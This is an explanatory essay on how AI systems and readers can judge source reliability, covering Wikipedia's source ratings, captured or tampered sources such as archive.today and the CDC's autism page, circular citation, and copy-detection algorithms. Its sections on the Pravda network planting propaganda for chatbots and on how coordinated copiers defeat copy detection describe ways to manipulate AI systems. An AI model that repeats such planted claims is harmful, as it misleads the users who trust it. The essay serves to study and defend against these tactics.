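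English Wikipedia's decisions don't bind the other language editions. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.2 million articles, in 314 editions, that cited at least one source on the English list. Only 12 editions had their own lists in May 2023, and editors were actively maintaining only six of those. The English list covered 1,156 web domains, compared with 211 for the Chinese list, 60 for the Russian and 51 for the Swedish.

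Six years after English Wikipedia deprecated the Daily Mail, 181 language editions still cited it. Russian Wikipedia often cites lenta.ru, a Russian online newspaper that English Wikipedia has blacklisted. Some of these differences are disagreements about what counts as a reliable source, and the English editors aren't necessarily right.

Other citations may have spread by translation. Among articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source, 73% of those in Uzbek and 58% of those in Hebrew had begun as translations, compared with under 5% in large editions such as German and Russian. The Uzbek figure is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't report what share of all Uzbek articles are translations. They used a single snapshot of each article, so they couldn't tell whether translators copied the citations before or after English Wikipedia downgraded the sources. If translators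 copied them before, a later correction to the English article would not automatically reach the translation. An AI system that stores its translation or summary of a page can miss later corrections in the same way.

### Predicting ratings from editing behaviour

Few Wikipedia editions have enough volunteers to rate hundreds of sources. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict ratings from how editors treat a source, without reading its text. They collected the editing histories of 84,027 English articles about climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and the media, along with versions in other languages. For each web domain they calculated 52 measures, such as how long its citations survive and the share of removals made by registered users. They then trained a program to use these measures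 to distinguish sources rated reliable on the English list from those rated unreliable. In the main tests, they held out one source at a time and trained the program on the rest.

They scored the program by its macro F1. For a single category, precision is the share of the program's choices that belong there, and recall is the share of the category that the program finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

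Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two categories, so the program can't score well by calling every source unreliable. It scored about 0.80 in English, from 0.75 for history to 0.88 for COVID-19, and 0.83 with all five topics combined. In the combined test it recognised 85% of 159 reliable domains and 82% of 234 unreliable ones, so it got about 66 of the 393 wrong. The score fell to 0.65 for languages with medium-sized communities.

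If editors begin to remove a site's citations faster than before, a program like this might give an early warning that the site's rating may be out of date. But editors also remove citations because of the ratings, so the program could partly be detecting the effect of the ratings it is meant to predict. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested this by using only edits made before July 2018, when the list began. With the same amount of data, the predictions were noticeably worse, although the edits still contained some useful information. The program also gives each source one verdict based on its whole history, so the study doesn't show whether editing behaviour changes before the rating does.

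The program mistakenly classed ResearchGate, where researchers upload papers, as reliable. The list rates it unreliable because the site does not review uploads. Editors may be citing it for free copies of papers that journals have already reviewed, in which case the journal is the real source.

### The missing measure of accuracy

The citation study and the prediction study both treat the editors' ratings as correct, without comparing them with how often the sources were right. A program that predicted every rating perfectly would therefore reproduce the editors' mistakes.

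D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, compared Wikipedia's list with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Only 272 of the list's 1,156 domains had a rating there, and the two sets of ratings agreed weakly. This doesn't show which set is more accurate, and Wikipedia's editors rate Media Bias/Fact Check itself as generally unreliable. The comparison of language editions mentions other research that found high agreement among expert ratings of news sites. Such agreement is good evidence only if the raters judge independently, but at least one editor in the 2022 Fox News discussion cited a new rating from the company NewsGuard as part of the reason for a vote.

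CNET corrected over half of the more than 70 finance articles its AI tool wrote, which gives at least a rough error count. But the corrections followed outside pressure, and there is no matching figure for articles by CNET's own staff, which may contain errors that nobody looked for. A proper test would have people check random claims from CNET articles published before and after October 2020, without knowing the dates.

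The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because someone noticed each change. CNET is a large site, and two news organisations, Futurism and The Verge, investigated it. If a small trade magazine declines and nobody notices, no entry will record when it happened. The typical delay across all sources is therefore probably longer than CNET's 28 months, but the list doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. Still, the cases show that volunteers can keep ratings with dates and topics for hundreds of sources, and the citation study suggests that other editors act on the ratings.

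### Old entries and misread labels

Many ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources list are old. In June 2025, the part of the list from Baidu Baike to Dotdash Meredith had 77 entries, and editors had last discussed 36 of them (47%) in 2020 or earlier. They last discussed the news programme Democracy Now! in 2013 and the entertainment site Digital Spy in 2012. Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American politics, has a marginal rating from 2016, partly because anyone could once edit it. Ballotpedia now says that professional staff write all its articles, so it may deserve a better rating.

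An old rating may still be right, but the fact that no one has reported a change in the source supports the rating only if someone would probably have reported one. The lack of reports would be good evidence that nothing had changed at the BBC, which editors discuss constantly, but it is weak evidence for Burke's Peerage, a guide to aristocratic families that few people check.

Another weakness is that some ratings are based on small discussions. In an archived debate about the list on Wikipedia, an editor proposed requiring three discussions with at least five participants each, and removing entries that nobody had disputed for ten years. In Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, a longer collection of ratings, editors are expected to record the date of each discussion and the level of participation, and the guide notes that a rating from a single discussion is easier to overturn. But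 extra participants don't always add evidence. In the Fox News debate, one editor voted for deprecation by citing the examples that the proposer had collected. Unlike a program that counts votes, a closer who weighs arguments can allow for this repetition.

The labels are not bans, though people often mistake them for bans. The Daily Mail's entry includes a warning about this mistake, since editors can still cite the paper in rare cases for statements about itself. After the ADL decision, the organisation's chief executive complained that Wikipedia had "silenced" it. *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* argues in response that people had overstated the severity of the decision.

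Editors can also give sources the same label for different reasons. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Further classification*, a page about Wikipedia's perennial sources list, explains that the middle rating covers sources that are neither generally reliable nor generally unreliable. Editors couldn't agree about Democracy Now!, for example, but they agreed on several limited uses for China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party owns. They narrowly decided against deprecating China Daily because so few other sources on China were available. Its rating therefore depends on both its accuracy and how much editors need it. An AI system that copied only the labels would treat the two outlets alike. If it also read the summaries, it could use China Daily for the Chinese government's position and look for other sources on disputed political events.

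## Cases in which trusted sources were captured or tampered with

Wikipedia's editors rate a source by its name or web address, and tracking algorithms similarly keep one record per source. Anyone who takes over a source therefore inherits its reputation. On the day control changes, a reader's count of the source's right and wrong reports still gives the old estimate of its reliability, Wikipedia's table still shows the old label, and a reader entitled to believe the source by default has no reason to stop. The captor can exploit that trust until someone notices the change.

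### How a reputation changes hands

The simplest way to capture a trusted source is to buy it. The buyer gets its name, subscribers and old articles, usually legally and often in public, as with CNET. The first sign is the sale, which a reader can find in a company register or a press release.

A political takeover may leave a news source's formal owner in place. In March 2020 Miklós Vaszily, a businessman close to Hungary's government, bought half of the company that sold advertising for Index, then the country's leading independent news site. In June, Index's journalists changed the site's public gauge of its own independence from "independent" to "in danger". In July the management dismissed the editor-in-chief, Szabolcs Dull, and more than 70 journalists resigned within days. These events don't show whether later articles were less accurate, but most of the people who had earned the site's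 record no longer worked there.

A web address can also keep its reputation after its publisher abandons it. Publishers rent their addresses, and when one stops paying, anyone can take over the address and the old links that lead to it. The Hairpin, an American women's website, closed in 2018, and a Serbian entrepreneur later bought its address and filled it with AI-generated articles. A reader could have noticed the closure, the gap in publication and the change in style. Registration records sometimes reveal a change of owner too, although a buyer who acts before the old registration is deleted may keep the original registration date.

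Someone can also alter the stored copy of what a source published. Readers who check a quotation against that copy then get the wrong answer, though the source may be blameless.

### archive.today

The website archive.today has stored copies of web pages since 2012, and nobody has publicly established who runs it. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 links to it on around 400,000 English Wikipedia pages. Most of the links let readers check a citation after the original page had vanished.

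In January 2026, people noticed hidden code on archive.today's CAPTCHA page. According to heise online's *Archive.today*, the code made each visitor's browser contact Jani Patokallio's blog every 300 milliseconds. The aim was to overload the blog, where Patokallio had written about the archive's hidden operator.

Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that Wikipedia's editors then opened a request for comment on 7 February. The main objection to dropping archive.today was that many pages survived nowhere else. On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had changed some stored pages, replacing one of his own aliases with Patokallio's name. The discussion closed two days later with a decision to deprecate the site, remove the links and eventually blacklist it.

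As far as anyone knows, archive.today had the same operator throughout, so this was tampering without capture, and checking for a new owner would not have revealed it. The first sign was the attack on the blog, about five weeks before the evidence of altered pages. Editors had already been wary of the site years earlier. They blacklisted it in 2013 over spam links, unapproved bots and doubts about how it operated, then reversed the decision in 2016.

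The incident shows that the operator of archive.today will change a page when he has a motive, and outsiders can't know all his motives. One editor objected, correctly, that a single incident in unusual circumstances doesn't show that he tampers with pages in general, and most of the stored pages are probably intact. A copy from archive.today is still useful when another archive holds the same text.

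Random checks would have been a poor way to discover the problem. If ten of the 695,000 linked copies had been altered, a random check of 1,000 would have had about a 1.4% chance of including even one. An AI system can protect itself better by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, whenever it reads a page. If the hash later differs, the text has changed, but this method can't detect tampering that happened before the first reading. Even an honest archive can hold a misleading copy, because some websites can show its software different text from what they show people.

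### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main public health agency of the United States. For years, its page on vaccines and autism said that research showed no link between the two, citing a 2013 CDC study (HealthDay, 2025). On 19 November 2025, the agency reversed this message. In the new text, quoted by ABC News, the agency says that the denial of a link is "not an evidence-based claim" because research hasn't ruled out infant vaccines as a cause.

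The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk. Senator Bill Cassidy said the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had assured him that the CDC would not remove such statements, and Newser's *CDC Adds Asterisk to Page on Autism, Vaccines* (2025) links the kept heading to that assurance. A program that compared only the headings would have missed the reversal.

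The evidence on vaccines and autism had not reversed. In NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cites more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that found no link. The health department told ABC News that the CDC's new text reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

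A tracking algorithm would have trouble scoring the new sentence as right or wrong, because the page misleads by raising the standard of proof for a single claim. A study can show that any effect is smaller than some amount, but not that it is exactly zero. If evidence-based claims required proof of exactly zero effect, no claim that one thing doesn't cause another would qualify.

The first signal in this case was a change of leadership. Kennedy, whom Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* describes as a longtime vaccine sceptic, took office in February 2025, nine months before the page changed. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In August the White House dismissed the agency's director, and several senior officials resigned. Other medical bodies publicly disagreed with the page within a day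 or so after the change. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, some researchers said they expected more unreliable statements from the agency.

### Between deference and distrust

Always deferring to government health agencies doesn't work, because an AI system that did so would now repeat the CDC's new text. Disbelieving everything the CDC says doesn't work either, because the system would lose the agency's disease counts and its advice on food poisoning, some of which has no good substitute.

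Suppose an agency's scientists are right 90% of the time and err equally often on true and false claims, so that their statements have a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose there is a probability *c* that the agency's leaders dictate the statement on a given subject, whatever the evidence. When the agency says what its leaders want, the likelihood ratio is

[c + 0.9(1 − c)] / [c + 0.1(1 − c)].

Suppose an agency's leaders dictate a given statement with probability c. The agency contradicts them only when they haven't dictated the statement, which has probability 1 − c. This factor multiplies the probability of a contradicting statement equally whether the statement is true or false, so it cancels and the likelihood ratio stays at 9.

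| Chance that leaders dictate the statement | Likelihood ratio if they want it | Likelihood ratio if they oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 9 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9 |

Even a 10% chance of interference (*c* = 0.1) nearly halves the strength of the evidence when a statement suits the leaders. On subjects they don't care about, *c* is close to zero and the source's old rating still holds. *c* will be a guess, and the calculation depends on knowing what the leaders want, which is easier to learn about a politician who has campaigned on the subject than about a newspaper's secret owner.

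A change to an agency's page can be correct even if politicians ordered it. Agencies should revise their advice when the evidence changes, and a new government may correct a page that the previous one distorted. An AI system can better judge the change by checking whether the new text cites new studies and whether the agency's own specialists agree with it.

Foreign agencies are useful for comparison because the same leaders don't control them. In December 2025 the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed the evidence again and reaffirmed that vaccines don't cause autism. Kennedy could not have dictated that conclusion. But the committee relied on many studies that were already public, so its agreement with other agencies adds less evidence about vaccines than it might seem to. Comparing agencies works less well for recommendations, such as the age at which children should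 get a vaccine, because countries have different diseases and budgets. Some agencies may also simply follow the CDC.

Archived versions show that a page has changed and roughly when, which the current page may not mention, but they don't show which version is right. A model's training can also serve as a rough archive. A model trained before November 2025 will have learned the CDC's old position, and if it finds that the current page contradicts that position, it has good reason to consult other sources before choosing between the two.

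This kind of comparison is getting harder for news. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that publishers are limiting the archive's access because they fear AI companies will train on its copies. The woman whose local newspaper changed hands in January may therefore find no archived copies from December.

### Material planted for AI systems

Publishing false material where chatbots will find it, so that users who trust them will believe it, is a cheaper way to reach people than buying a newspaper. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The network put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, takes this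 as a sign that the articles are meant for machines to read (*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025).

The Russia-linked Pravda network can also benefit from other sites' reputations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's sites, which could give Russian state material Wikipedia's credibility.

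NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link. Since two of the chatbots don't cite sources, it is hard to say where many of the errors came from.

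Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, later reported a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they had put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) mentioned a Pravda site. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a falsehood. Copilot gave nearly all of the 34, so it must have mentioned the network in close to a third of its 104 answers, well above the 8% average.

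The two studies measured different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written in the role of a propagandist, and its scorers counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues checked whether the chatbot confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, without which it is impossible to work out how much of the gap each difference explains.

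All 34 mentions of the network came in answers to ten narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims mentioned it. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot's search finds little but poor material. They argue that if the network had "groomed" the models by flooding the web, its sites should have turned up for all sorts of questions.

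This argument is weaker than it looks, because a flood of false articles would also have most effect where nothing competes with it. Both explanations therefore predict mentions on obscure topics. Lawfare notes that disinformation can exploit data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that the Pravda network does it, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. The missing coverage seems to explain when these falsehoods get through, but it doesn't show what the publishers intended.

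Chatbots also cite a source more often than they present its claims as true. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Nearly one answer in five referred to a Russian state-controlled outlet, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources in responses*. Such a reference can be appropriate, for instance when a user asks what the Russian government has said.

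A chatbot's answers to a published test can improve without the chatbot getting better at judging sources. In NewsGuard's audit, six of the ten chatbots accepted the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. In November, when that claim and another from the audit were already widely known to be false, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried both. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected them and linked to fact-checkers.

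### Tests from 2026

In a newer test, the British think tank Demos used more recent claims, taking 50 from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers questioned five models in English, German and French. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims in some way.

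The second figure is more worrying for source tracking because Prigozhin's role and the sanctions were public, so these models could have identified who was behind the foundation without checking any claims. But the models were not the strongest of 2026. They included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says it has retired and never offered in ChatGPT, and a small Mistral model without the checks built into that company's finished product.

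In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested the six most widely used chatbots in the United States, all with web access, on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots clearly refuted the story about three quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

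| Test | Systems | Material | Clearly rejected | Repeated or supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 claims, 450 answers | 48% | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 questions, 416 answers | Not measured | 5% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, 2026 | 5 models | 50 claims in three languages | 52% | 17% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 15 stories, 180 answers | About 75% | Up to 25%, including muddled answers |

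The rise from 48% to 75% probably reflects some real progress, but the 2026 test left out the pretend propagandist, so it was easier.

NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. For this comparison, it counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot's answer as a failure only if nothing in it challenged the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. But such context can be of little use. One of Meta AI's answers attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

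The propagandists in that case impersonated a trusted magazine in a video, without buying the magazine or breaking into its website. A system could have caught this by looking for the story on the magazine's site.

A government that controls its country's press may influence AI models without targeting them. A study in *Nature*, cited by NPR, found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern was similar for other countries with little press freedom. Asking the same question in two languages may therefore reveal a slant that sources in a single language would share.

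### Why nobody knows how common capture is

Like Wikipedia's best-known downgrades, these cases came to light only because somebody noticed a change. Suppose investigators have found 20 captured outlets among 10,000. The true number is 40 if they detect half of all captures, and 400 if they detect one in twenty. We can't determine the detection rate from the known cases alone.

Audits have a similar gap. They measure how often a chatbot fails when asked about a falsehood that fact-checkers already know, but not how often users ask about it. If one question in 100,000 touches on a planted claim and chatbots fail on a quarter of those, users get 2.5 bad answers per million questions. If it is one question in 1,000, they get 250. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask, which would help estimate this frequency. Audits would still miss claims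 that no fact-checker has caught.

The cases are better evidence about warning signs than about how often capture happens. At Index and the CDC, outsiders could see a change in who held power months before they had errors to count. But these cases may make capture look easier to foresee than it is, because a quiet takeover, with no announced sale or resignations, is the least likely to become a case study. To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to pick outlets at random and check their articles. If a captor falsified 2% of an outlet's articles, researchers would need to check about 150 random articles from that outlet for a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

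## Circular citation and the counting of copies as evidence

A false article does more harm once other sites repeat it, because readers tend to take agreement as confirmation. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and three sources that are each right 90% of the time report it. If they are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 9:

0.25 × 9 × 9 × 9 ≈ 182, which is a probability of about 0.995.

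If the second and third sources copied the first, only the first report counts as evidence. The odds that the claim is true are then 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the probability stays at about 0.69. Three independent sources would all affirm about one of every 800 false claims, while a single source and its two copiers would all affirm 80.

Readers often can't tell whether a later source copied an earlier one. Suppose it copied with probability *c* and otherwise checked the claim itself. The likelihood ratio for its report then follows the same formula as for an agency whose leaders may have dictated a statement that suits them.

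| Chance that each later source copied | Multiplier for each later report | Probability after all three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |

### How a claim comes to confirm itself

Circular citation happens when people support a claim by citing later sources that repeated it. On Wikipedia this usually begins when someone adds a claim without a source. A journalist looks up the subject and repeats the claim without mentioning Wikipedia. An editor looking for a source then finds the journalist's article and cites it. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

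The release date of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, is an example of circular citation. The watch came out in 1989, but in 2009 someone changed its Wikipedia article to say 1991. The BBC repeated the wrong year in a 2011 article. Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as reliable, so the error now had a citation they would accept and was hard to remove, even though inquiries to primary sources repeatedly gave 1989. The correct year returned only after the American television station KSNV described the mistake in 2019, which gave editors a published source to cite.

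A better rating for the BBC would not have helped, because the BBC is reliable but hadn't added an observation of its own. Dates would have helped more, because the BBC's article appeared two years after the claim entered Wikipedia, whose edit histories show when each statement was added. A later date doesn't prove copying, since the BBC's writer could have asked Casio, but it is a reason to give the article less weight.

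Deleting the claim may not end the loop. In 2007 an editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor removed the claim in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source from 2011. By then the word had started to appear in books, so the claim that people use it had become partly true, which can't happen with a claim about a watch's release date.

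Some people create loops on purpose. A marketer or propagandist can place a story with a minor outlet, wait for a larger one to repeat it, and then cite the larger one.

### A medical claim with few observations behind it

Scientists cite their sources, which makes repetition easier to trace. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one claim through every English-language paper on it in PubMed, an index of medical research. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis and injures those muscles. He found 242 papers that addressed the claim, with 675 citations between them. At least 200 papers presented it as likely or established.

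Greenberg compared the ten papers with relevant experimental data. Four supported the claim, but they all came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres. The other seven patients had five or fewer affected fibres, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

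The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so dislike of a rival laboratory doesn't explain the gap.

Most of the support reached later authors through review articles. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of supportive citations leading from one paper to another, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. The number of chains is a poor measure of the evidence because chains multiply quickly. A paper that cites three reviews, each of which cites three studies, already creates nine. But the percentage shows how heavily the literature depended on a few reviews that contained no new data.

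The claim also became firmer as authors repeated it. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the statement that the deposits come first. Another paper reported tests of five patients for the protein from which β amyloid forms. The tests found none in three patients and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited these results as support.

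Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time. In this simulation, an algorithm similar to those search engines use to rank pages classified five of the six neglected papers as "authorities". An AI system that ranked the real papers this way would have neglected the same papers that the researchers did.

He studied only one claim, so his results don't show how common the problem is, and he did no experiments to test whether the claim was true. He found mostly selective repetition and few closed loops. Selective repetition would mislead a reader who counts papers as badly as closed loops would, since about 200 articles accepted a claim that rested on four papers from one laboratory.

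### How shared errors reveal copying

Websites often copy without citing anything. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs that spread across the web. To discount such copies, a program has to infer the copying from what the sites publish.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a way to detect copying between sources. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so careful sources will often agree on the right answer, but independent sources will seldom make the same mistake.

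Suppose two online bookshops list authors for the same books. Each shop gets 20% of its own listings wrong, each book has 100 possible wrong answers, and a shop that copies takes 80% of its listings from the other. Dong and colleagues used these values in their main test, and their formulas give the following probabilities for a single book.

| What the two shops list | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
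|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | ÷ 5 |

One shared error is as strong a sign of copying as about 33 shared truths. Suppose two bookshops have 20 books in common and agree on 16, and the initial probability of copying is 0.2. If all 16 shared answers are right, the probability falls below 1%. If two of the 16 are wrong, it rises above 99%. Shared errors are much weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, where there is only one way to be wrong. By the same arithmetic, each shared error on such a question multiplies the odds of copying by about 4.

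The program needs to know which answers are wrong, but that is what it is trying to find out. It therefore works in rounds:

1. It estimates the probability of copying for each pair of sources, at first without assuming which answers are right.
2. It counts votes for each answer, giving less weight to likely copiers. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, they count as 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 votes.
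3. It treats the answer with the most votes as correct, recalculates the probabilities of copying, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

Dong and colleagues tried this on 877 bookshops' listings for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. Simple voting got 71 right, and voting with copy detection got 83. Weighting the shops by their estimated accuracy as well raised the figure to 87, and allowing for similar author lists raised it to 89.

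Weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying got 79 right. In simulations with many copiers, however, it did worse than simple voting because it gave extra weight to the errors of sources that others had copied.

### Working out who copied whom

Shared errors don't show which source copied the other, but a difference in accuracy can help. If the listings that two shops share are much less accurate than the rest of one shop's listings, that shop probably copied the shared ones.

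*Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (2009), by the same researchers, also uses update times as a clue. A source that always updates second may be copying or just slow. Copying is more likely if the second source repeats the first one's mistakes, or makes an update after the facts have changed again.

The researchers collected Manhattan restaurant listings from 12 websites every week from January to March 2009. They found signs of copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of sites. One site, FoodBuzz, had added restaurants after they closed, which a site doing its own research would be unlikely to do. The researchers didn't know which sites really copied, so they couldn't say how many of the 12 findings were correct. In simulations, where they did know, their method for detecting copying was nearly always right about independent sources, but it was right only 88% of the time about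 two sources that had both copied a third.

### What defeats copy detection

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong and colleagues also tested whether a group of dishonest sources could get the program to accept a false answer. The group faced 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent. When the dishonest sources copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them failed. When they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when their leader was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its answers. A captor trying to deceive an AI system would be using much the same method if they kept unrelated facts, such as football results, accurate.

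Copies of a good source are also hard to detect. If two sources are each right 98% of the time, each true claim they share raises the odds that one is copying the other by less than 2%. A hundred websites could copy an excellent newspaper for years and look almost independent. If someone then took control of the newspaper, its first false report would appear to have a hundred confirmations.

A language model can also hide copying by rewriting an article so thoroughly that a program looking for shared phrases finds none. Dong and colleagues' method compares facts such as dates instead of wording, and a wrong date will usually survive the rewriting. But a program has to extract those facts first, and the rewriting may remove misspellings and odd details that would have revealed the copying. The 2009 tests used tables of listings, so they don't show how well the method would work on rewritten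 prose.

Computing time also limits copy detection, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of sources. The 877 bookshops form about 385,000 pairs, and a million websites would form about 500 billion. *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports that looking for copying can make finding the true answers 10 to 100 times slower.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

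Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, on 27 October 2025. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared Wikipedia with 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all of them, which they collected over the three days after the launch. Of these articles, 56% carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia.

Some articles without the notice were copies too. Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on an Indian power station both had the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996", the kind of shared error that copy detection relies on. Grokipedia's citations would not have revealed the copying, because only about one in 100,000 led to Wikipedia or its sister projects.

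The researchers also measured how similar the articles were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. Two independent articles about the same power station would also be fairly similar, so these scores are weaker evidence of copying than the notices and the typo.

The two encyclopedias also shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. But Grokipedia cited poor sources more often. On Grokipedia, 5.5% of articles cited a site that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% on Wikipedia. This comparison uses Wikipedia's own ratings, and Triedman works part-time for a company in the Wikimedia group. But a separate set of ratings, which combined several expert assessments of news sites, gave a similar result. The study describes Grokipedia's first version, and the site may have changed since.

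A chatbot that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may therefore be reading one statement twice. If a statement first appears in Grokipedia, a loop can form when a journalist or another AI system repeats it and Grokipedia later cites that repetition as a source. Triedman and Mantzarlis studied what Grokipedia cites, so their results don't show how often chatbots cite Grokipedia.

### When a model and its users learn from each other

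A loop can also form without any published documents. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which an AI and its users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements. At every step, the AI combines the users' current beliefs into an estimate and sends it to each user, who combines it with her own measurements. She treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier belief. The AI then makes the same mistake with her next belief, which already includes its estimate.

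Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own evidence. With N participants, N − 1 of them are users. One user's evidence reaches the AI with weight λ₁ and returns to every user with weight λ₂. A round trip therefore multiplies its total weight by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last, so early measurements outweigh all later ones and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, this happens once both weights are above 0.1.

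"Wrong" in this theorem means off by any amount. If 100 users measure independently, the value they settle on will probably be close to the truth, since it averages many early measurements. A shared error in the early measurements is more worrying, because later evidence can't correct it. Qiu and colleagues point out that the condition also won't necessarily hold for an AI with millions of users, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight.

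The researchers also simulated 100 users with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. On one question, about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated users began in two camps, but after 200 rounds almost all of them held the same view. Because the question has no agreed answer, the simulation can't show that opinions converged on a falsehood, only that they converged.

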